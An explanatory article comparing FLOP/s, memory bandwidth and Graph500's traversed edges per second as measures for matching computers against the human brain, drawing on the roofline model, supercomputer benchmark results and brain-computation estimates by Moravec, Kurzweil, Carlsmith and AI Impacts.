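# FLOP/s, memory bandwidth and traversed edges per second as measures for comparing computers with the brain

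## What do FLOP/s, memory bandwidth and traversed edges per second measure?

Floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), memory bandwidth and traversed edges per second (TEPS) are measures of computer performance. FLOP/s is the number of additions and multiplications that a machine carries out each second. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units each second. TEPS is the number of links in a very large network that a computer follows each second. Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence have often relied on comparing computers with the human brain, mostly in FLOP/s. Critics argue that moving data, rather than arithmetic, limits both brains and the computers that imitate them, and they propose using memory bandwidth or TEPS instead.

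The choice of measure matters because two machines with nearly equal FLOP/s can run the same program at very different speeds. TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists Japan's Fugaku at 442 petaFLOP/s and Switzerland's Alps at 435 (one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second). Those scores come from Linpack, a test program that solves a large system of linear equations. Another test program, HPCG, also solves linear equations, but of a kind that needs very little arithmetic for each number fetched from memory. On HPCG, Fugaku reaches 16.0 petaFLOP/s and Alps 3.7 (TOP500's *HPCG*, 2026). Fugaku is more than four times as fast on this test, although Alps has the higher theoretical maximum, 575 petaFLOP/s against 537.

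### Operations, bytes and delays

An operation here is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form similar to scientific notation. Multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total counts as two operations. "FLOP" refers to the number of operations in a job, and "FLOP/s" to the number a machine performs per second. Much of the literature instead writes "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the rate, which are easy to confuse.

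Peak FLOP/s is the rate a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit did useful work on every clock cycle. Achieved FLOP/s is the rate it reaches when running a real program. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the TOP500 list since June 2026, has a peak of 2,736 petaFLOP/s and achieved 2,198 on the Linpack benchmark, or 80 percent. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, achieved 64 percent of its peak. Both percentages are high because Linpack suits such machines unusually well.

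A FLOP/s figure also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used for each number. Physical simulations mostly use 64 bits, while 16, 8 or fewer are enough for AI models. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them at once. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company NVIDIA, has a theoretical peak of 34 teraFLOP/s (34 × 10^12) in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and 67 in its special units for multiplying matrices, but 1,979 in 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 in 8-bit. The last two figures assume "sparsity", a mode in which half the entries of a matrix are zeros and the chip skips them. NVIDIA notes in small print that the figures for ordinary dense matrices are half as large, which gives about 990 teraFLOP/s, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, for dense 16-bit work. The H100's theoretical peak therefore varies about a hundredfold, depending on the precision,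 the units used and whether sparsity is assumed.

The precision of the arithmetic can change which computer ranks higher. LineShine beats El Capitan on the ordinary Linpack test, which uses 64-bit numbers. On a version that allows shorter numbers for most of the work, LineShine reached 7.92 exaFLOP/s (7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s), 3.6 times its ordinary score. According to Tom's Hardware, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s on that version, more than nine times its own ordinary score and about twice LineShine's result on the same test.

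Other quantities describe how a machine stores and moves data. Memory capacity is the number of bytes it can hold, which is 80 gigabytes for the H100. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can pass between that memory and the arithmetic units. The H100's is 3.35 terabytes (3.35 × 10^12 bytes) per second, so the chip can read its entire memory about 42 times a second. These figures refer to external memory (DRAM), which sits beside the processor. The chip also has a much smaller and faster on-chip memory (SRAM) next to the arithmetic units. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which bytes can pass between chips or between machines, and it is usually lower than memory bandwidth. One H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips over NVIDIA's links, and 128 gigabytes per second with the rest of the server over the standard connection.

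Latency is the delay before a requested item arrives, and it can make a machine slow even when its bandwidth is high. Suppose that each 8-byte number in memory contains the address of the next number a program needs, and that each read takes half a microsecond. The program then reads 16 million bytes per second, about one two-hundred-thousandth of the H100's bandwidth, and more bandwidth would not make it faster. Chips reduce the effect of latency by keeping thousands of requests under way at once, which works only when a program has that many independent requests to make.

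Memory capacity and bandwidth are easy to confuse because new chips tend to improve both. NVIDIA lists the same FLOP/s for the H100 and its successor, the H200, but the H200 has more memory (141 gigabytes) and 43 percent more bandwidth (4.8 terabytes per second). NVIDIA advertises that the H200 runs large language models twice as fast. In its test on one such model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the H200 handled 32 inputs together and the H100 only 8. The doubling shows a large gain with no change in peak FLOP/s, but it does not isolate the effect of bandwidth, because the larger memory left room for more inputs at a time.

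FLOP/s and memory bandwidth have also grown at very different rates. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) estimated in *AI and Memory Wall* that over 20 years the peak FLOP/s of server hardware rose about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth about 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth about 30-fold. Latency has been harder to improve than bandwidth. William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted in 1995 that processor speed would outpace memory speed, and coined the term "memory wall" for the problem. A comparison with the brain based on FLOP/s would therefore show about 600 times more hardware progress over those 20 years than one based on memory bandwidth.

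### The roofline model

Whether arithmetic or bandwidth limits a program depends on the program as much as on the machine. The roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, offered to programmers and chip designers as a simple visual aid, puts both into one formula:

attainable FLOP/s = min(P, B × I)

P is the machine's peak FLOP/s and B its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. I is the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs per byte fetched from memory. A program that performs 10 FLOP per byte on a machine that fetches 10^12 bytes per second cannot exceed 10^13 FLOP/s, whatever the machine's peak. A graph of attainable FLOP/s against intensity rises and then goes flat at P, like the outline of a roof, hence the name.

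The slope meets the flat part at an intensity of P/B, which Berkeley Lab calls the "machine balance" in its training slides. For an H100 doing dense 16-bit arithmetic, this is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s divided by 3.35 × 10^12 bytes/s, or about 300 FLOP per byte. To keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, a program must perform about 300 operations per byte it fetches, or 600 per 16-bit number.

Multiplying a matrix by a single vector falls far short of that. A matrix of 16-bit numbers with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 10^8 entries and fills 200 megabytes. The calculation uses each entry once, for one multiplication and one addition, so it takes 2 × 10^8 FLOP and has an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte, ignoring the small vector. By the formula, the H100 can then attain at most 3.35 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a third of one percent of its peak. The arithmetic would take 0.2 microseconds, but reading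 the matrix takes 60. Doubling the chip's FLOP/s would therefore save almost no time, while moving to an H200 would cut the 60 microseconds to about 42.

If the program instead has many vectors to multiply by the same matrix, it can fetch each matrix entry once and use it for all of them. The number of vectors that share one reading of the matrix is called the batch. With a batch of 64, the intensity is close to 64 FLOP per byte, and with about 300 the H100 reaches the corner of its roofline. Multiplying two full 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP. If the chip moves each matrix between memory and processor only once, it moves 600 megabytes, and the intensity is more than 3,000 FLOP per byte. At that intensity, peak FLOP/s limits the speed and bandwidth hardly matters.

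Gholami and colleagues measured the difference on an ordinary Intel processor. They compared two early language models with nearly the same structure, BERT-Base and GPT-2. BERT processes the whole text at once, so it multiplies matrices by matrices. GPT-2 produces text one piece at a time, so it repeatedly multiplies its matrices by a single vector. The two models need nearly the same number of FLOP for a text of a given length, but GPT-2 took much longer at every length they tried.

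The roofline is an upper bound, and programs often fall below it. The formula uses full bandwidth, which a program that waits on latency does not achieve. Its intensity is based on the bytes that move between memory and chip. According to Berkeley Lab's slides, this number can be very different from the number of bytes a program requests, since the chip may keep some data in its on-chip memory for reuse. If all the data fit on the chip, the relevant bandwidth is that of the SRAM, and the slope of the roof is much steeper. If the data are spread over many chips, interconnect bandwidth may replace B. The same program can have several rooflines, and the lowest one limits its speed.

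### Linpack and HPCG on the same machine

The gap can be large on a whole machine. LineShine scored 2,198 petaFLOP/s on Linpack in June 2026 and 22.0 on HPCG, one percent as much. It ranks first on both lists, and TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the top ten systems in November.

Both programs solve systems of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, so precision cannot explain the difference. Linpack's equations are dense, meaning that every unknown appears in every equation. The program can split the table of coefficients into blocks, load a block onto the chip and reuse each number many times, much as in matrix-matrix multiplication. HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) has sparse equations, in which each unknown appears in only a few. Such equations arise when a simulation divides a solid or a fluid into cells that each affect only their neighbours. HPCG mostly multiplies a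 sparse matrix by a vector. Each non-zero entry in the matrix takes 8 bytes for its value and commonly 4 more for its position, and contributes two operations, or one sixth of a FLOP per byte. At that ratio, almost all of a modern machine's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

| Machine | Peak (petaFLOP/s) | Linpack | HPCG | HPCG as share of Linpack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LineShine | 2,736 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
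| El Capitan | 2,821 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 537 | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 2,056 | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,980 | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Alps | 575 | 435 | 3.7 | 0.8% |

The share in the last column of these TOP500 figures varies more than sixfold, so no fixed factor converts one score into the other. HPCG also measures more than memory bandwidth, because the chips have to exchange results over the interconnect, and a slow network can lower the score.

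### Traversed edges per second

Unlike HPCG, whose results are expressed in FLOP/s, TEPS does not count arithmetic operations. It comes from Graph500, a benchmark for work on graphs. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with links (edges) between some of them, such as people and their friendships or web pages and the links between them. Bader, Berry and colleagues (2017) specify the procedure in *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)*, which goes back to drafts from 2010. The search test runs as follows.

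1. The program generates a random graph. Whoever runs the test chooses its size as a power of two, and the graph gets 16 times as many edges as vertices. The generator spreads the edges unevenly. It then renumbers all the vertices at random and shuffles the list of edges, so that a vertex's neighbours do not lie close to it in memory.
2. The program turns the list of edges into whatever data structure its designers prefer. The benchmark times this step separately, and it does not enter the TEPS score.
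3. The program picks 64 starting vertices at random from those that have at least one link to another vertex.
4. From each starting vertex in turn, it runs a breadth-first search. It finds all the neighbours of the starting vertex, then all the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on until it has found everything within reach. For every vertex it records the "parent", the vertex from which the search arrived.
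5. After each search an untimed check confirms that these parents form a valid tree: no loops, no missing vertices, no links that were not in the graph.
6. The program divides the number of edges in the part of the graph that the search covered by the time the search took. This is the TEPS value for that search.

The 64 values are then combined using the harmonic mean, the appropriate average for rates. If one search ran at 100 billion TEPS and another at 300 billion over the same number of edges, the harmonic mean is 150 billion, while the arithmetic mean is 200 billion. The harmonic mean is lower because it accounts for the slow search taking three times as long. The specification also includes a second test, which finds shortest paths through a graph with weighted edges and has its own TEPS value.

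This involves hardly any arithmetic. At each edge the program looks up a vertex, checks whether the search has already reached it and, if not, records a parent. The lookups are difficult because the vertex may be anywhere, quite possibly in another machine's memory, and the program cannot determine which vertices it will need next until it has examined the current ones. Memory also tends to deliver data in blocks of about 64 bytes, of which such a search may use only 8. A TEPS score therefore depends on latency, memory bandwidth under scattered access and the interconnect. It also depends on the software, because the specification leaves the choice of search algorithm open and every edge in the region searched counts toward the score, including any that the algorithm avoided inspecting. NVIDIA took first place on the 31st Graph500 list with 410 trillion TEPS on 8,192 H100s. The graph had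 35 trillion edges, so one search lasted less than a tenth of a second.

Graph500 grew out of dissatisfaction with Linpack. In *New standard proposed for supercomputing* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2010), the Sandia researcher Richard Murphy objected that Linpack "doesn't measure performance for the applications we need". Those applications searched for connections in huge, loosely structured collections of data, such as network logs, medical records and social networks, whereas the supercomputers of the day suited simulations of three-dimensional physics. The speed of such searches depends mainly on how many small, nearly random accesses a machine can sustain across its memory and interconnect. Sandia's Rob Leland added that on the coming generation of machines, moving data would use more power than computing with it.

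The organisers also wanted to change what manufacturers built. Murphy told iTnews that the TOP500 list had succeeded in making manufacturers care about FLOP/s, and that Graph500 should make them care more about moving data. The first Graph500 list, in November 2010, gave some evidence that arithmetic and moving data are different abilities. Intrepid, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory, came first on Graph500 but only 13th on the TOP500. This evidence is thin, though, because only nine machines were tested, and none could handle a graph from the two largest size classes.

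### Neurons, synapses and spikes

TEPS was linked to the brain from the start, at least as an illustration. Sandia's announcement gave the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as one of its examples of large graphs. It put the cortex at 25 billion neurons with about 7,000 connections each, which is 1.75 × 10^14 connections if each is counted once.

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends its own. When its inputs push the voltage across its outer membrane past a threshold, the neuron produces a spike (also called an action potential), an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. The spike travels along a thin fibre, the axon, which branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. When the spike reaches a synapse, it triggers the release of chemicals that slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Some synapses have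 a stronger effect than others, and these strengths change as the brain learns. A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike through one synapse, so a single spike from a neuron with 2,000 outgoing synapses can cause 2,000 synaptic events.

*Brain performance in TEPS*, an estimate by the research group AI Impacts, uses figures of about 10^11 neurons and between 1.8 × 10^14 and 3.2 × 10^14 synapses for the whole brain. That is 1,800 to 3,200 outgoing synapses per neuron, and as many incoming ones. AI Impacts counts both, which gives 3,600 to 6,400 links per neuron. Counted the same way, a vertex in a Graph500 graph has 32 links on average.

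Neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second in short bursts, but the average over the brain is far lower. AI Impacts puts it between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second, which means that nearly all neurons are silent at any given moment. Most of the uncertainty about how many signals cross the brain's synapses each second comes from the firing rate, because the high and low estimates of that rate differ by a factor of twenty, while those of the number of synapses differ by less than a factor of two.

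## Why is the brain usually measured in FLOP/s, and what does that leave out?

According to Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to multiply the number of synapses by an average firing rate, then assign some unit of computation to each synaptic event. Published estimates of this kind run from about 10^12 to 10^17 units per second, mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. Older estimates are often in "calculations" or "operations" rather than FLOPs, and Carlsmith treats one calculation as roughly one FLOP.

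### Parity forecasts

Interest in these numbers came largely from attempts to forecast AI simply by estimating the brain's computing power and extrapolating the growth of computers to find the year they would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind.

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first processing of what a person sees. In 1988 he treated it as a device for detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, one such detection took a computer about 100 calculations. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he allowed ten detections per fibre per second, since people cannot tell separate images apart much faster than that:

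10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

By his figures the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000 and arrived at 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion, adapting to changes in light and suppressing vision during rapid eye movements. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells send to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. However, he is very unsure how the networks would scale up, and he suspects that they use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

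In 1999, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computation at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each. In 2005, he scaled up from software that imitated the part of the hearing system that locates sounds, and got 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, gave him 10^15. He put the upper bound at 10^19 for a simulation good enough to reproduce an individual personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for every synaptic event. His 2005 figures alone differ by a factor of 100,000.

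Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that a fast enough computer would still need the right software. Kurzweil gave software a chapter, but Moravec argued that computing power was what held AI back at the time.

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked what a computer would need to copy the workings of a brain. The answer depends on how much detail the copy includes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their figures for the three levels of detail that participants in a workshop on the subject thought most plausible. A "spiking neural network" represents neurons and the spikes they exchange. "Electrophysiology" adds the electrical currents within each neuron, and "metabolome" adds the concentrations of chemicals. The years are the earliest in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough computing power, and they vary with whether the two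 extrapolated from supercomputers or from ordinary commercial machines.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, commodity trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The 2019 date was too early. In 2020 a V100, then a common NVIDIA chip for AI, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. A million dollars' worth would have supplied 10^16 FLOP/s, one percent of the 10^18 required. Carlsmith also suspects an error in the 10^18 figure. Elsewhere in the chart, Sandberg and Bostrom multiply the number of simulated parts by the FLOP per part and the time steps per second, which for the spiking network would give 10^15 × 10 × 1,000, or 10^19.

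### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can perform, given the right software. He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to model the signals between the brain's cells:

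total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signalling

Carlsmith's estimate for synaptic transmission assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. Many earlier writers assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses a lower rate mostly because of the brain's limited energy supply. Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

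In the simplest model, each event takes one FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. In a real synapse, the current that a spike sets off rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. One published estimate allows 40 FLOP for this, and Carlsmith uses 100 as his high figure, to leave room for other complications. At 1 to 100 FLOP per event, synaptic transmission comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

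Firing decisions are the calculations that determine whether a neuron spikes. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, so this might look like a negligible addition. But the estimate charges for a synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second or less, whereas a typical simulation updates every neuron at every time step, often 1,000 times a second or more. The cost depends on the neuron model:

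- A simple threshold function of the kind used in artificial neural networks, computed every 10 milliseconds, takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 for 10^11 neurons.
- The Izhikevich model, a pair of equations that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond. That is about 10^15 for the brain.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the flow of ions through the neuron's membrane. It takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, about 10^17 for the brain. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider this much detail unnecessary.

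Nobody knows how the brain learns, and Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method. He bases his estimate on known learning rules. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons on both sides of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. He concludes that up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event would probably cover learning, which is within the range for synaptic transmission. Other forms of signalling, such as chemicals that spread through the fluid between cells, are mostly slower, less precisely targeted or rarer than spikes, so he adds nothing for them.

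The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a 10,000-fold range. (Adding three components of up to 10^17 each would give up to 3 × 10^17, but Carlsmith considers the inputs too rough for the difference to matter.) In the synaptic part of the estimate, the largest uncertainty is how many FLOP each synaptic event requires, which contributes a factor of 100. The number of synapses and the firing rate contribute a factor of ten each.

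The true requirement could also lie outside the range. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) needed a seven-layer artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculates that this network needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. He gives this estimate limited weight, because a smaller network might do the same job and because this one predicts every spike and voltage very precisely.

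An example from computing suggests that the estimate could instead be far too high. Suppose someone who did not understand the V100 applied the same method to it, allowing one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle. The chip has 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second, so they would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 10^14 it performs. The estimate would be too high because the method models parts whose individual behaviour does not matter to the result. If groups of neurons work together as single units, an estimate based on individual synapses could be too high for the same reason. Carlsmith finds the reasons for thinking his range too high more convincing than those for thinking it too low.

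He checks it against other approaches:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
| --- | --- |
| Signals between cells (mechanistic method) | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Neural network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| An image classifier compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | at most 7 × 10^21 |

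The image classifier needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second, about as many as a person can recognise. To scale this figure up to the whole brain, Carlsmith has to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much larger the classifier would have to be to match human vision. He admits that one of these guesses is arbitrary. The energy limit comes from Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. With the brain's 20 watts, a computer at body temperature could perform at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased at least one bit. Computers can in principle calculate while erasing very few bits, so this is not a strict ceiling, but most of the evidence suggests that the brain uses far more than the minimum energy. Carlsmith also sketches an estimate based on the brain's communication, but gives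 it little weight.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is required. He also estimates the minimum needed for a narrower task, running a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the role it plays in the brain. He gives 15 percent to less than 10^13 FLOP/s, 30 percent to the range 10^13–10^15, 30 percent to 10^15–10^17, 20 percent to 10^17–10^21 and 5 percent to anything higher. These probabilities are his personal degrees of confidence, and he warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low numbers.

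### Unlimited memory and bandwidth

For all of these figures, Carlsmith assumes that memory, bandwidth and every other resource are available in whatever amounts the arithmetic needs, with no significant overheads. He excludes only absurdly large amounts, such as enough memory to store the answer to every possible question in advance. This idealisation lets him study one quantity at a time, but he calls the focus on FLOP/s a key limitation and notes that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in AI or in brain modelling. He therefore warns that nobody can tell from his numbers which actual computers could match a brain.

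An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so one chip meets Carlsmith's central figure. But if each of 10^14 synapses takes up one byte, they fill 100 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Storing them would take 1,250 chips, which together have more than 1,000 times the FLOP/s in Carlsmith's figure. This calculation covers only storage and leaves out how fast the chips could read the synapses.

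A shortage of memory can also increase the number of operations a simulation needs. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the neuron model above, ran a very large brain simulation whose synapse strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program recalculated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step instead of storing it. A FLOP/s requirement that assumes ample memory would have been too low for his computer.

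Software is a separate obstacle. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. By 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and Carlsmith does not think a shortage of FLOP/s was the main reason.

### The case for FLOP/s

Carlsmith's basic argument is that a computer has to perform the operations a task requires. A machine that can perform only 10^12 operations per second cannot complete a task that requires 10^15 within a second, however much memory it has and however fast its connections are. Sufficient FLOP/s is therefore a necessary condition. But a computer also has to move data fast enough, so the argument shows that FLOP/s is relevant to the comparison, but not that it should be the only measure.

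FLOP/s also has the advantage of not depending on a particular computer design. Carlsmith's estimates assume only that enough arithmetic can reproduce what the brain does, not that brains and computers are built alike. A fixed program needs about the same number of FLOP on any machine, but the number of bytes it moves varies more because it depends on the size of the on-chip memory. Operations are therefore a good starting point for estimating a requirement before choosing the hardware. This advantage is limited because the hardware may force a change of program, as Izhikevich's simulation shows.

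Carlsmith used FLOP/s mainly because his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed brain-based FLOP/s figures to estimate when it would become feasible to train various AI systems (*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, 2020). Training a network involves running it many times, so the FLOP needed for one run helps to predict the total. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. In Cotra's forecasts the brain estimate is a guide to the size of a future AI system, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil took the date when hardware matched the brain as a guide to when AI would match it too.

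### Objections and replies

The brain does not perform floating-point operations, so a reader commenting on the AI Impacts page argues that measuring it in FLOP/s is meaningless. The commenter points out that simulating a few large molecules and their surroundings can take a powerful computer, while an old home-computer processor is easy to simulate, but this does not mean that the molecules compute more than the processor.

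Carlsmith answers with an analogy. Someone who knows only a steel bridge and wants to build one from brick can work out how many bricks would be enough. The steel bridge contains no bricks, and a better design might use fewer. In the same way, he looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough, and he doubts that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has any single clear meaning. This meets the objection, but it weakens the parity forecasts. If 10^15 FLOP/s is merely enough, the year computers reach it is not the year they equal the brain. Better algorithms might have needed far less, and without the right software the machine would still fall short.

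Precision is easier to deal with, although many estimates for the brain do not state it. Carlsmith cites evidence that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits and that a neuron's voltage carries 6 to 7 bits of usable detail, and guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate for synaptic transmission. At 8-bit precision, 10^15 FLOP/s is about half of what one H100 can do in dense arithmetic, while at the usual 64-bit precision it would take about 30 H100s. Stating the precision removes this sixtyfold ambiguity, which is large for anyone buying hardware but small beside the 10,000-fold range of the estimate itself.

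A more serious problem is that Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a simulation advances in steps of one millisecond, a synapse that receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second receives none in at least 999 steps out of 1,000. A program that performed one operation per synapse at every step would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, instead of the 10^13 to 10^15 at the low end of Carlsmith's estimate. He regards this as an engineering problem rather than a fact about the brain, and notes that some new chips are designed to skip multiplications by zero. Software can also avoid the unnecessary operations. A large simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) updated neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrived.

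These replies support the count of operations, but they don't justify comparing it with the peak FLOP/s on a chip's data sheet. The H100's sparsity mode skips only half the entries in a matrix, not 999 in 1,000. A program that handles only the active synapses may perform just one addition for each synaptic strength it fetches, and according to the roofline model, such a program runs far below the chip's peak. So a computer with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s may be unable to perform 10^15 of the scattered operations Carlsmith has in mind per second.

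Finally, the estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. AI Impacts found published figures from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, some of which it considered not credible on their face. Sandberg and Bostrom's full list runs from 10^15 to 10^43, with the highest figure for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules. Much of this spread arises because some estimates are for copying a brain's chemistry, which takes far more computation than matching its abilities. But even Carlsmith's narrower range corresponds to about 17 years of hardware progress at the rate that Gholami and colleagues estimated for the peak FLOP/s of servers, so it is a poor basis for predicting the year when computers will match the brain.

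Even a wide range of estimates can settle some questions. In 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's range, so a lack of raw arithmetic probably wasn't what kept the largest computers from matching the brain's abilities. Using another unit would not remove all the uncertainty, because estimates of the data that a brain-like computer must move also depend on the number of synapses and how often they receive spikes. Counting synaptic events alone would avoid the hundredfold uncertainty about the arithmetic in each one, but would leave open how much work an event requires.

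## How many edges per second does a brain traverse, and can a computer match it?

In May 2015, AI Impacts published an estimate of the brain's performance that counts signals and leaves out the arithmetic at each synapse. It treats the brain as a graph with neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, so each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge. By this count, the brain traverses 18 to 640 trillion edges per second (TEPS). The highest Graph500 score at the time was 23.8 trillion TEPS, by Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. AI Impacts concluded that if communication is the main bottleneck, both for brains and for computers that do the same work, existing hardware could probably match a brain, or at least reach a thirtieth of its performance.

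### The case for counting signals

Much of the time and money spent on running large computers goes to communication. The number of connections needed for processors to communicate quickly grows faster than the number of processors. If every processor had a direct line to every other, 10 processors would need 45 lines and 100 would need 4,950. Real machines use fewer lines, but the problem still gets worse with size. AI Impacts had the impression that researchers in 2015 typically ran a neural network on a single machine to avoid this problem, and thought communication could well become a very large bottleneck as networks grew.

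The brain also seems to devote a lot of resources to communication. AI Impacts estimated from Lennie's figures that at least 10 percent of the brain's energy goes to sending signals, and it believed that axons make up a substantial part of the brain's mass. Evolution would presumably have put these resources to other uses if communication had not been worth them. This suggests that communication matters, but it is weak evidence that communication is the bottleneck, since up to 90 percent of the energy could be going to something else. AI Impacts also acknowledged that a computer with a different architecture from the brain's might have a different bottleneck.

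The brain's communication is also easier to estimate than its computation. Nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations, or therefore how many operations it performs. Spikes seem to carry most of its long-distance communication, and they are much easier to count. Specialised chips also complicate forecasts based on FLOP/s, because they can do a particular kind of arithmetic far faster than a general-purpose computer. AI Impacts expected them to improve communication much less, though it had not investigated this. Gholami and colleagues estimated that peak FLOP/s in server hardware has grown much faster than interconnect bandwidth, which is consistent with that expectation.

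AI Impacts also valued its TEPS estimate as a relatively independent check on the older FLOP/s estimates, but its figure for the brain is less independent than it looks. It multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate, and most FLOP/s estimates start from the same product, so an error in the firing rate would throw both off by the same factor. Carlsmith's range for synaptic events also includes the entire TEPS range.

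TEPS adds new information only about computers, because machines rank differently by TEPS than by FLOP/s. The table combines TOP500's figures with the TEPS scores listed in June 2025 by Graph 500, the organisation behind the benchmark.

| Machine | Peak (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | TEPS (trillions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fugaku | 537 | 16.0 | 204 |
| Aurora | 1,980 | 5.6 | 69 |
| Frontier | 2,056 | 14.1 | 30 |

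Frontier has nearly four times Fugaku's peak FLOP/s but about a seventh of its TEPS. Memory bandwidth does not explain the gap either, because the two machines have similar scores on HPCG, which does little arithmetic per byte. Aurora has less than half Frontier's HPCG score but more than twice its TEPS. Software is unlikely to account for most of these differences, since Frontier and Aurora both ran programs derived from Fugaku's.

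### The calculation and its assumptions

AI Impacts multiplied the number of synapses by the average number of spikes per second:

low estimate: 1.8 × 10^14 × 0.1 = 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS

high estimate: 3.2 × 10^14 × 2 = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

It suggested reading the result as a lower bound on the communication a computer needs to simulate every connection and every spike in a brain. An AI system that does the same tasks in some other way might need far fewer signals, so the bound does not apply to it.

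The calculation leaves out communication inside neurons. A neuron receives its inputs on long, branching extensions, and signals interact there before they reach the point where firing starts. AI Impacts accepted that its figure could therefore be too low. It thought the omission tolerable because nearly all long-distance communication runs between neurons, and distance is what makes communication resource-intensive.

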